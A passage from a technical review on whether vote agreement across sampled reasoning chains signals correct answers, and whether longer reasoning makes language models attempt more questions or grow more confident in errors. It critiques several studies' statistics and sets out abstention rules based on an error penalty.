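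A simpler explanation for a good part of the gap could be the smaller number of chains, even if each additional chain were just as informative as before. At any given budget, the long-reasoning vote share comes from fewer chains, and in mathematics the vote share of gpt-oss-20b at high effort rose from 70.3 with two chains to 81.2 with eight.

Long reasoning can also change which questions a model gets wrong, so the AUROC can fall even when the system becomes more useful. Suppose that with short reasoning a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always unanimously, and makes 40 errors, 30 with split votes and 10 unanimous. The AUROC is (30 × 1 + 10 × 0.5)/40 = 0.875. If long reasoning turns the 30 split cases into unanimous correct answers and leaves the other 10 errors unchanged, all 100 answers are unanimous and the AUROC drops to 0.5. But a system that answers only when the chains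 are unanimous now answers all 100 questions with 90% accuracy, whereas before it answered 70 with 86% accuracy.

### Certainty after the reasoning is finished

In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. The test used 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object appears in a photograph. Singal measured how well answer entropy separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones. Answer entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of its final answer. The result could be read as evidence that reasoning destroys uncertainty signals altogether.

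The AUROC was 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers without a chain of thought, but 0.492, no better than chance, for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons first. Singal's explanation is that the reasoning has already determined the answer. Once a chain has concluded that there is a dog in the picture, the next word is nearly certain to be "yes", whether or not there is a dog.

This score is not agreement across chains. Singal ran each model once per question with greedy decoding and included no comparison with voting. The difference between the two signals follows from a standard identity. If x is the question, Z the reasoning and A the final answer, then

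H(A | x) = H(A | x, Z) + I(A; Z | x)

The left side, H(A | x), is the uncertainty about the answer before any reasoning exists, and answer entropy across many chains estimates it. H(A | x, Z) is the uncertainty left once the reasoning is complete, which Singal's score measures for one chain. The mutual information, I(A; Z | x), is the uncertainty that depends on which reasoning the model writes. Suppose six of ten chains conclude "yes" and four "no", each with complete certainty. Singal's score is 0 for every chain, but the entropy across the ten answers is 0.67 nats. Sampling several chains could therefore recover a signal that is absent from the answer tokens of any single chain. Singal names sampling at a temperature above zero as the most useful next experiment.

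The drop to chance is also less general than it appears. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, another model that reasons first, scored 0.716 on the same questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 0.662 on HallusionBench, a harder set of visual questions. The chance-level result also rests on 34 wrong "yes" answers, so random variation could move it by roughly 0.1 in either direction. In addition, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking failed to give a clear yes or no on 22% of the questions, while the instruct model always gave one. If those were the questions it was least sure about, their absence would make the remaining errors harder to detect.

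In mathematics, a completed chain often determines the answer less firmly. Yu and colleagues added "The final answer is" to completed chains and had the model generate the answer again by greedy decoding. The second answer matched the first for 87.6% of correct chains and only 24.7% of incorrect ones. Scoring each chain only by whether its two answers match would give an AUROC of about 0.81 across all these chains. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a trained score that combines this check with token probabilities had an AUROC 1.8% higher than the vote share over eight chains.

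### Voting and the quality of the reasoning

All the text models in Del and colleagues' study are open and have at most about 30 billion parameters, and Singal's have eight or nine billion. There is much less evidence on leading commercial models. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether voting improves the reasoning behind the answers or only the answers. He ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 chains.

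The study measured faithfulness with a probe from earlier work. The researcher asked each model for the answer alone, without any reasoning, and compared it with the answer from each chain. A chain counted as "faithful" if the two answers differed, on the view that the reasoning had made a difference, and as unfaithful if they matched.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | "Faithful" chains with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
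|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 54%, 51%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 27%, 89%, 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 26%, 21%, 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 44%, 48%, 54% |

Mehta's results do not adequately support the conclusion that the effect of voting depends on the model. Of eight comparisons with the accuracy of a single chain, only GPT-5.2's gain at five chains was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and eight tests at the 5% level will often produce one such result by chance. Mehta also concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains, but this cannot explain Claude's lower score, because each chain is sampled independently of the others.

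For the same reason, the share of "faithful" chains should stay about the same however many the system samples. A jump from 27% to 89% and back to 66% suggests a fault in the measurement. For instance, if the program failed to read some of the direct answers, those chains would count as faithful. Claude's accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible for 100 problems each marked right or wrong, so some results must be missing. GPT-5.2's 78% with one chain looks low, since the much smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 94% on GSM8K in Del and colleagues' runs. Mehta's program took the last number in the response when it found no recognised answer format, so some of the gain from voting may have come from correcting the program's misreadings.

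Even a flawless version of the probe would not show whether reasoning is sound. When a model can do an easy sum without written working, it gives the same answer with or without the working, so the probe labels sound reasoning unfaithful. The probe also labels a chain faithful if the chain changes a correct first answer to a wrong one. The study therefore leaves open whether voting gains reflect better reasoning, and Mehta did not test whether the vote share predicts which answers are right.

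### High agreement in larger models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agreement predicts correctness on leading models. Its main study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which are not reasoning models. For a course assignment, 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from GPQA Diamond and AIME. The share of samples that gave the majority answer correlated positively with whether that answer was right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

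GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement among its sampled answers, but that agreement was a weak predictor of correctness. On GPQA Diamond, its majority answer had a vote share of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Declining to answer below that threshold would have raised accuracy only from 48% over all cases to 52% on the cases it answered. When Ding's students asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

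Part of this agreement came from the models' bias towards certain option letters, regardless of content. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 of the questions and sampled again. Across the different orders, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer, by content, on only 35% of these questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. If the options are in the same order for every chain, this bias pushes all the chains towards the same letter and inflates the vote share.

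A smaller check covered three Claude models that reason internally, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA Diamond questions.

| Model | High-agreement answers that were wrong | Rank correlation of vote share with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 0.44 |

For Opus 4.7, the percentages imply that about 42 of the 48 questions had a vote share of at least 0.8, and about 15 of those were answered wrongly. Of the other six, about five were wrong. A system that declined to answer below 0.8 would have withheld about five wrong answers and one right one, but it would still have given about 15 wrong answers, three quarters of the total.

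Forty-eight questions are too few to rank the models, because the 95% intervals for the correlation overlap, running from 0.19 to 0.67 for Opus 4.7 and from 0.54 to 0.90 for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7's accuracy of 58% is also surprisingly low, since Qwen3-30B-A3B gets about 70% on the full GPQA Diamond set in Del and colleagues' runs. Ding asked the Claude models for direct answers, could not control the temperature, and found that a minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models were all marked wrong on the same six questions. If the key is wrong on some of these, the true error rate at high agreement is lower than 36%.

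## Whether longer reasoning produces more confident errors

When people say that longer reasoning makes a model more confidently wrong, they may mean that it attempts more questions, that it errs more often on the questions it attempts, or that it is more certain of its wrong answers. Each claim needs different evidence, and studies often support only one.

The hallucination ratio, which is the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, can rise because the model attempts more questions or because more of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions after short reasoning and gets 20 wrong, then answers 80 after long reasoning and gets 40 wrong. Its hallucination ratio doubles from 20% to 40%, although half of its answers are wrong in both cases. Counting abstentions at each reasoning length under the same prompt is enough to show whether the model attempts more.

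Comparing error rates across reasoning lengths requires answers to the same questions. The questions a model declines after short reasoning are mostly hard for it. If it answers them after longer reasoning, its average error rate rises even if its other answers are no worse. A cleaner test requires the model to answer every question at every reasoning length.

To test whether longer reasoning makes a model more confident in its errors, researchers need to measure its confidence in wrong answers, and they should compare only the questions it gets wrong with both short and long reasoning. Suppose short reasoning produces 20 errors, ten with a stated confidence of 60% and ten with 90%, for an average of 75%. If longer reasoning corrects the ten less confident answers and leaves confidence in the other ten unchanged, the average confidence of the remaining errors rises to 90%.

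### More reasoning, more attempts

The broadest evidence on attempts comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested 14 reasoning models without search or other tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble ordinary search queries, while the FRAMES questions require combining several facts. For example, one FRAMES question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

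The researchers varied reasoning length in whichever way each model allowed. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini have an effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens, which ran from 256 to 2,048 for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude. The other five were small Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Whenever one of these was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait", up to 12 times.

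Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort and scored almost the same. Longer reasoning also often increased errors. On SimpleQA, the hallucination ratio rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, by 12 for o3-mini and by 9 for GPT-5.

Zhao and colleagues traced the new errors by taking the questions that a model got wrong at high effort but not at low effort and checking its low-effort responses. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of those responses were abstentions and the rest were correct answers. On the other two benchmarks, more than 85% were abstentions. This is direct evidence that longer reasoning made the model attempt more questions.

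The evidence on error rates is less clear. At low effort, GPT-5 answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 14.9% wrongly, a selective accuracy of 74%. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and selective accuracy, which stayed at about 52% as effort rose. Together with the 9-point rise in errors, this implies that at high effort overall accuracy was only about 43% and selective accuracy about 65%. For every 11 extra questions GPT-5 answered, it gained about 2 correct answers and 9 errors. But it had previously declined these questions, so the lower selective accuracy doesn't show that longer reasoning made it answer wrongly where it would otherwise have been right.

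A second prompt, which did not mention declining, is a cleaner test. Under it, the accuracy of GPT-5 and o3-mini hardly changed as their reasoning grew longer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fluctuated without a trend, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose and then slipped. For these models, longer reasoning seems to have made little difference to whether they answered a given question correctly.

Comparing the models with one another is risky because their main prompts differed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 ran without the instruction to decline when unsure, although GPT-5 mini still declined 37% of SimpleQA questions at low effort. Claude was also the only model instructed to use all of its thinking tokens.

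### Where errors fell, and where the budget ran out

Longer reasoning reduced hallucinations in two models on all three benchmarks. Grok-3 mini's hallucination ratio fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA and by about 8 on the others, although it still made more errors than comparable open models. Most of the improvement again came from the models declining to answer more often. Of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA, 93.1% became abstentions for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

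Gemini 2.5 Pro differs on FRAMES, where 71.5% of the errors that disappeared between budgets of 256 and 512 tokens became correct answers. One question asks who would have been British Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the summary of the model's reasoning ends at her new birth year, 1958, and the model answers Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, the summary reaches 1968, the year she would have turned ten, and the model correctly answers Harold Wilson.

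Very small budgets also cut off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, but it often responded with "I don't know". When the budget was large enough for the model to finish reasoning, it answered more questions, many of them wrongly. Part of its rise in errors therefore comes from removing an artificial limit, and may be weak evidence of what happens when a model that has already finished reasoning continues for longer.

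### The case for confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leads to confirmation bias, in which a model invents details that support its early guess. Their example is a question about when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b lists 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities, expresses uncertainty, and declines to answer. At high effort, it tries several years, repeatedly returns to 2005, produces a supposed list of Fellows that includes his name, and answers 2005, although the correct year is 1993.

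The evidence that this example reflects a general pattern is thin, because it comes from a single model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers measured how far into each reasoning chain the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, this fell from 45.7% of the way through at low effort to 17.2% at high effort, which they interpreted as earlier commitment to a wrong answer. However, the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long on average. If chains that ended in errors lengthened by the same factor, the wrong answer first appeared later at high effort, after about three times as many tokens (0.172 × 8 ≈ 1.38 low-effort chain lengths, against 0.457).

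Wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer chains, but longer text has more room for any kind of repetition. A useful comparison would be how often correct answers recur in chains of the same length. If they recur just as often, repetition may simply be how the model checks an answer.

### Reasoning switched on and off

All of these comparisons start from a model that already reasons. Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with reasoning on, at a low setting, and off (or at the minimum for the GPT-5 models). The table gives the SimpleQA results, with coverage and selective accuracy calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination ratios.

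| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Hallucination ratio, off → on | Coverage, off → on | Selective accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 56% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 63% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 42% → 71% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 61% → 72% | 38% → 36% |
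| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 81% → 33% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 53% → 37% | 8% → 9% |

Across SimpleQA and FRAMES, reasoning raised accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons and lowered the hallucination ratio in 8. Selective accuracy rose in 11 and fell by about two points in the other, Claude on SimpleQA. So a modest amount of reasoning usually made the answers models gave more reliable, contrary to the error-rate claim.

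GPT-5, Gemini and Claude answered more SimpleQA questions with reasoning on, while GPT-5 mini and both Qwen models answered far fewer. Qwen3-8B declined 19% of the questions without reasoning and 67% with it. It could answer almost none of them correctly in either mode, so declining more often was a large improvement that accuracy alone would have missed.

### Fifteen chains instead of one

A system can also use extra computation to sample more chains instead of longer ones. Zhao and colleagues ran five models on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric with 1, 5, 10 and 15 chains, keeping each model's reasoning setting fixed and returning the majority answer. The hallucination ratio fell for every model as the number of chains grew. Going from 1 chain to 15 cut it by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy changed little, except for Gemini 2.5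 Flash, which gained 4 points on SimpleQA.

For questions that a single chain got wrong and the 15-chain vote did not, the next table gives the share on which the vote abstained. The vote answered the rest correctly.

| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9% | 85.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 98.6% |

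When "I don't know" counts as an ordinary answer, it can win the vote even if most chains guess, because abstentions match each other and guesses often don't. If six of 15 chains abstain and the other nine each give a different name, the vote returns "I don't know", although a single chain would more often have given a wrong name. If all nine had given the same wrong name, that name would have won, and voting would have made the error more likely.

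Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric is the only case where most of the removed errors became correct answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may have broader knowledge, or that Google's models may do better on questions that resemble search queries. They did not test either explanation.

For GPT-5 mini, longer chains raised the hallucination ratio, while voting over more chains lowered it with a similar number of tokens. One high-effort chain on SimpleQA used about 3,300 reasoning tokens and raised the ratio by more than 15 points compared with low effort. Fifteen low-effort chains would use roughly 4,400 tokens, at about 300 each, and voting over them lowered the ratio by 8 points. Also requiring a minimum vote share, which this experiment did not do, could probably remove more errors.

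### Why computation cannot supply a missing fact

Neither longer chains nor more of them did much for accuracy on these benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They consider an arbitrary fact, whose correct answer A is equally likely to be any of m candidates and which no amount of reasoning could work out. Adam Kalai's birthday is a good approximation, with m = 365. Training may or may not have stored the date in the model, M. A system then samples any number of chains, T, of any length, and derives a final response, R, from them:

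A → M → T → R

The arrows mean that each item depends on earlier ones only through the item just before it. The chains can contain no more information about the birthday than the model does, because everything else in them comes from random draws unrelated to the birthday.

The mutual information I(A; T) measures how much the chains reduce uncertainty about the answer. The information that the model and the chains jointly carry about A can be split in two ways:

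I(A; M, T) = I(A; M) + I(A; T | M) = I(A; T) + I(A; M | T)

Once the model is fixed, the chains add only randomness, so I(A; T | M) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(A; M | T) is at least zero. It follows that I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M), and the same argument applied to the final response gives

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

This is the data-processing inequality. To turn it into a limit on accuracy, suppose someone who has seen R wants to specify A. They need to state whether R is right, which takes at most log 2 of information, and, if it is wrong, which candidate is correct, which takes at most log m. If R is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty about A is therefore at most log 2 + e log m. The uncertainty at the start was log m, so I(A; R) is at least log m − log 2 − e log m. Rearranging gives

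accuracy = 1 − e ≤ (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

If a model contains no information about a person's birthday, I(A; M) is zero and accuracy cannot exceed ln 2 / ln 365, or 11.7%. This limit is loose, since guessing would be right only 0.27% of the time, but it holds however long the model reasons and however many chains are sampled. A system that answers 80% of such questions must give wrong answers to at least 68% of the full set.

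Despite this limit on what the chains reveal about the birthday, they can still show whether the model has learned it. Suppose a model has learned half the birthdays on a list. It gives the right date for those in 90% of its chains, and for the rest it picks a date at random in each chain. Two chains agree at least 81% of the time on a learned birthday and 0.27% of the time on an unlearned one. If they agree, the model has almost certainly learned the date. If they disagree, there is about an 84% chance that it hasn't, and more chains would make this clearer. The system can therefore detect that the model doesn't know a birthday without learning anything about the true date.

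Agreement among sampled chains cannot detect errors the model has learned, because the chains agree on a learned wrong date just as they do on a correct one.

Under the theory, reasoning can still help when a model holds relevant information but has not used it. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when reasoning was on, so its weights must have held many answers that it failed to produce with minimal reasoning. A search tool also lifts the limit, because the chains can then use information from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding obscure documents. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and hallucinations rose by more than 10 points.

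The rise in hallucinations does not follow from the theory, because a model that always declined when it lacked an answer would also satisfy the inequality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the tendency to attempt more questions after longer reasoning is an observation, and they leave its cause open.

### Questions that have no answer

A model should sometimes decline for reasons other than a missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with answerable ones for comparison. Its 20 datasets include questions that nobody can answer, as well as questions that rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or on events after training, or omit essential information. In one question of the last type, a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog and asks how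 much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the context from existing problems and keeping only the final question. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. An abstention could be a plain "I don't know", a caveat or a remark that information was missing. Llama 3.1 8B classified the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

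Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention fell by 24% on average after reasoning training. They evaluated 20 models, but this figure comes from only two comparisons: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Comparing each reasoning model with the model it was built from is a good design because it holds size and original training data constant. But both reasoning models were trained to imitate chains generated by another model, so the result may partly reflect that method and those particular chains.

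Tülu 3, another family of models, provides some direct evidence about the training method because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Abstention recall dropped after the RLVR stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers encourages models to give definite ones.

They also tested the effect of reasoning length within one model by cutting off s1.1 at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning improved the model's accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed about the same on the shortened GSM8K problems and worsened on another set of unanswerable word problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill showed the same trend. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

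s1.1 sometimes invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem. Reasoning traces also contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did, so a model could note that something was missing and still give a definite number. Repeated sampling might expose invented values if they differed between chains, but the answers would agree if every chain made the same natural assumption. *AbstentionBench* does not test this.

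The drop in abstention does not occur in every reasoning model. Qwen3-8B, for example, abstains much more often on SimpleQA. Detecting that a question lacks necessary information is also a different ability from detecting that the model never learned the answer, so reasoning could plausibly harm one and help the other.

### Certainty about wrong answers

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about certainty most directly in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer questions from SimpleQA and four multiple-choice benchmarks and to state their confidence, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They then separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at all three levels, so that the disappearance of easier errors at higher effort wouldn't skew the comparison.

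They measured expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the differences, with more weight on larger groups. On questions a model always gets wrong, accuracy is zero in every group, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude from low to high reasoning effort. Longer reasoning therefore made o3-mini somewhat more confident in its persistent errors, but the effect on Claude was small, and two models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for a general claim.

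Across all questions, deeper reasoning improved calibration on average. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the ECE fell by 5.5% between low and high effort. On SimpleQA, where accuracy rose only slightly, the ECE went up. A model can become better calibrated overall while also becoming more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose it states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right, so its ECE is 30 points. If longer reasoning raises its accuracy to 80% and its stated confidence to 95%, the ECE halves to 15 points, but the model is more confident in each remaining error.

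*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with counterparts that do not reason at length. Across six datasets, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, while its counterpart GLM-4 had 0.084 and 0.675. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 82.4% and 81.4%, so higher accuracy cannot explain much of the difference.

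Removing alternatives and changes of mind from the reasoning chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, while its accuracy stayed at about 73%. This suggests that considering other answers helps a model judge how sure to be. It also complicates the idea of confirmation bias, since a long chain can raise useful doubts about a guess as well as reinforce it.

However, Yoon and colleagues found no clear further gain in calibration when they extended reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of finished chains. This fits the SimpleQA results, in which switching reasoning on often helped a great deal but extending it usually did little for accuracy. The comparison by Yoon and colleagues is therefore compatible with that of Mei and colleagues, because the first mainly measures the benefit of reasoning at all and the second mainly measures the effect of adding more.

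Several other studies are less directly relevant. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found that longer thinking budgets made Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimate how confident climate scientists were in statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. A model that labels a statement "very high confidence" in this task is estimating the experts' certainty and may be quite unsure of its own estimate.

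*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports contrary evidence from tasks with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the tasks grew more complex, while models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as they found a smaller share of the solutions. These tasks lack a single short answer, so the result may not apply to ordinary factual questions.

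Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration eventually worsens as reasoning grows, but their data do not support this. They tested models on 47 trick questions and varied reasoning length only for Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. By their definitions, ECE cannot be smaller than that gap, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

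All this evidence uses confidence that models state or predict, which may not track agreement among chains. If gpt-oss-20b became confident in 2005 in one long chain about Mylopoulos, it might become confident in 2008 in another. Every chain would then state high confidence, but the low vote share would still show that the model was guessing. If the extra reasoning instead led every chain to 2005, voting would fail too. Del and colleagues found a lower AUROC for vote share under long reasoning, but those votes also used fewer chains, so the result can't show which of these happens. A better test would sample many chains at each effort level, on questions the model gets wrong at every level.

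## Turning the vote into a decision to decline

Whether a system should give an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on how costly a mistake would be. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the error penalty. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)λ

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than (1 − p)λ. Solving for p gives the break-even rule:

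answer only if p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. A threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions of each test question to make clear when a guess is worthwhile. Their examples pair a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives a penalty of 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.67.

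The p in this rule is the chance of being right, which may differ from the vote share. Suppose λ is 3 and eight of ten chains agree. The vote share is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75. But if answers with that vote share are right only 70% of the time, answering scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, and the system should decline.

The gap can be much wider than that. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from four OpenAI and Anthropic models. The majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five answers agreed and 61.6% of the time when any differed. Their coverage and accuracy figures imply that answers with four of five votes, a share of 0.8, were right slightly less than half the time.

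That contrast is probably smaller for ordinary questions. Thirty of the prompts were instructions, such as to write a sentence without digits. For these, the "answer" counted in the vote was a program's verdict on whether the response had followed the instruction, so the vote already used the grading result. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.963 on these prompts, but only 0.680 on arithmetic and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions.

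### Four rules and one set of votes

Suppose ten chains are sampled for a question about who won the Rosenblatt Award. Six end in "Michio Sugeno", two in "I don't know", and the other two in two different names. Suppose also that λ is 3 and that, on earlier questions with known answers, majority answers with a vote share of 0.6 were right 70% of the time.

| Rule | Applied to these votes | Decision |
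|---|---|---|
| Decline if "I don't know" wins the vote | It has 2 votes, Sugeno has 6 | Answer |
| Decline unless an answer has a strict majority | 6 of 10 is more than half | Answer |
| Decline unless the chains are unanimous | 4 chains do not say Sugeno | Decline |
| Decline if a calibrated score is below the threshold | 0.70 is below 0.75 | Decline |

Of the four rules, only the calibrated one takes the penalty for a mistake into account. If λ were 1, it would answer, because 0.70 is above 0.5.

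If "I don't know" can win the vote, the model sets the threshold for answering. This rule can work well, as the fall in hallucinations between 1 and 15 chains showed, but the model's threshold may not suit the penalty for wrong answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Gemma 27B, a Google model, becomes more likely to answer than to abstain once its confidence passes 38.6%. That would be the right threshold for a penalty of about 0.6. With a penalty of 3, the model would give many answers that lose points on average.

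The wording of the prompt also changes how often models abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with "Unknown" when the prompt offered that option, and repeated the questions without it. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. The study treats these abstentions as a bias, but whether they were mistakes depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. With 66% accuracy, the models should have answered at λ = 1 but were right to decline at λ = 3.

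A strict majority requires more than half the votes. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) used this rule with seven samples, so the model answered only if at least four made the same claim. A unanimity rule becomes stricter as the number of chains grows. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, three chains all give it 73% of the time, ten chains 35% of the time, and forty chains only 1.5% of the time.

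A unanimity rule also works differently for different models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, small models gave the same answer in all five samples on only 35–45% of questions. GPT-5 did so on 97.4% of the questions in one official test. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, when leading models erred, they typically chose the same wrong option in all five samples. With a unanimity rule, those models would decline very few questions and still give most of their wrong answers.

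### A strict majority on images and documents

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested the strict-majority rule on questions about images and long documents. They altered nearly half of their 2,079 questions so that the evidence no longer supported an answer, for example by masking part of a diagram or hiding a page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the system declined unless one answer received more than five votes.

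The researchers compared this with three other ways of abstaining. One used the model's stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, and another used its estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. For the third, an evidence check, they told the model to identify what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. The table gives the share of answerable questions answered correctly, the share of unanswerable ones declined, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a combined score from −1 to 1.

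| Method | Images: correct | Images: declined | Images: MCC | Documents: correct | Documents: declined | Documents: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60.6% | 0% | – | 66.7% | 0% | – |
| Strict majority of ten | 49.0% | 17.3% | −0.109 | 41.4% | 69.2% | 0.083 |
| Stated confidence | 60.7% | 5.5% | 0.113 | 60.0% | 76.6% | 0.368 |
| Estimated probability | 29.3% | 84.9% | 0.111 | 35.1% | 84.7% | 0.119 |
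| Evidence check | 64.3% | 62.8% | 0.334 | 46.4% | 82.8% | 0.284 |

The vote had the lowest MCC of the four methods on both sets. Stated confidence and estimated probability had an advantage because the researchers chose their thresholds on the test questions. The evidence check's lead over the vote is more convincing because the check had no threshold to tune and needed one response per question instead of ten.

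The negative MCC on images, which suggests that the vote declined the wrong questions, is partly an effect of the formula. The formula counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as the same kind of error as an answer to an unanswerable one. It would give a score of about −0.23 for declining half the image questions at random, although the study lists random abstention at 0. The published figures imply that the vote was slightly more likely to decline unanswerable image questions (about 17%) than answerable ones (about 12%).

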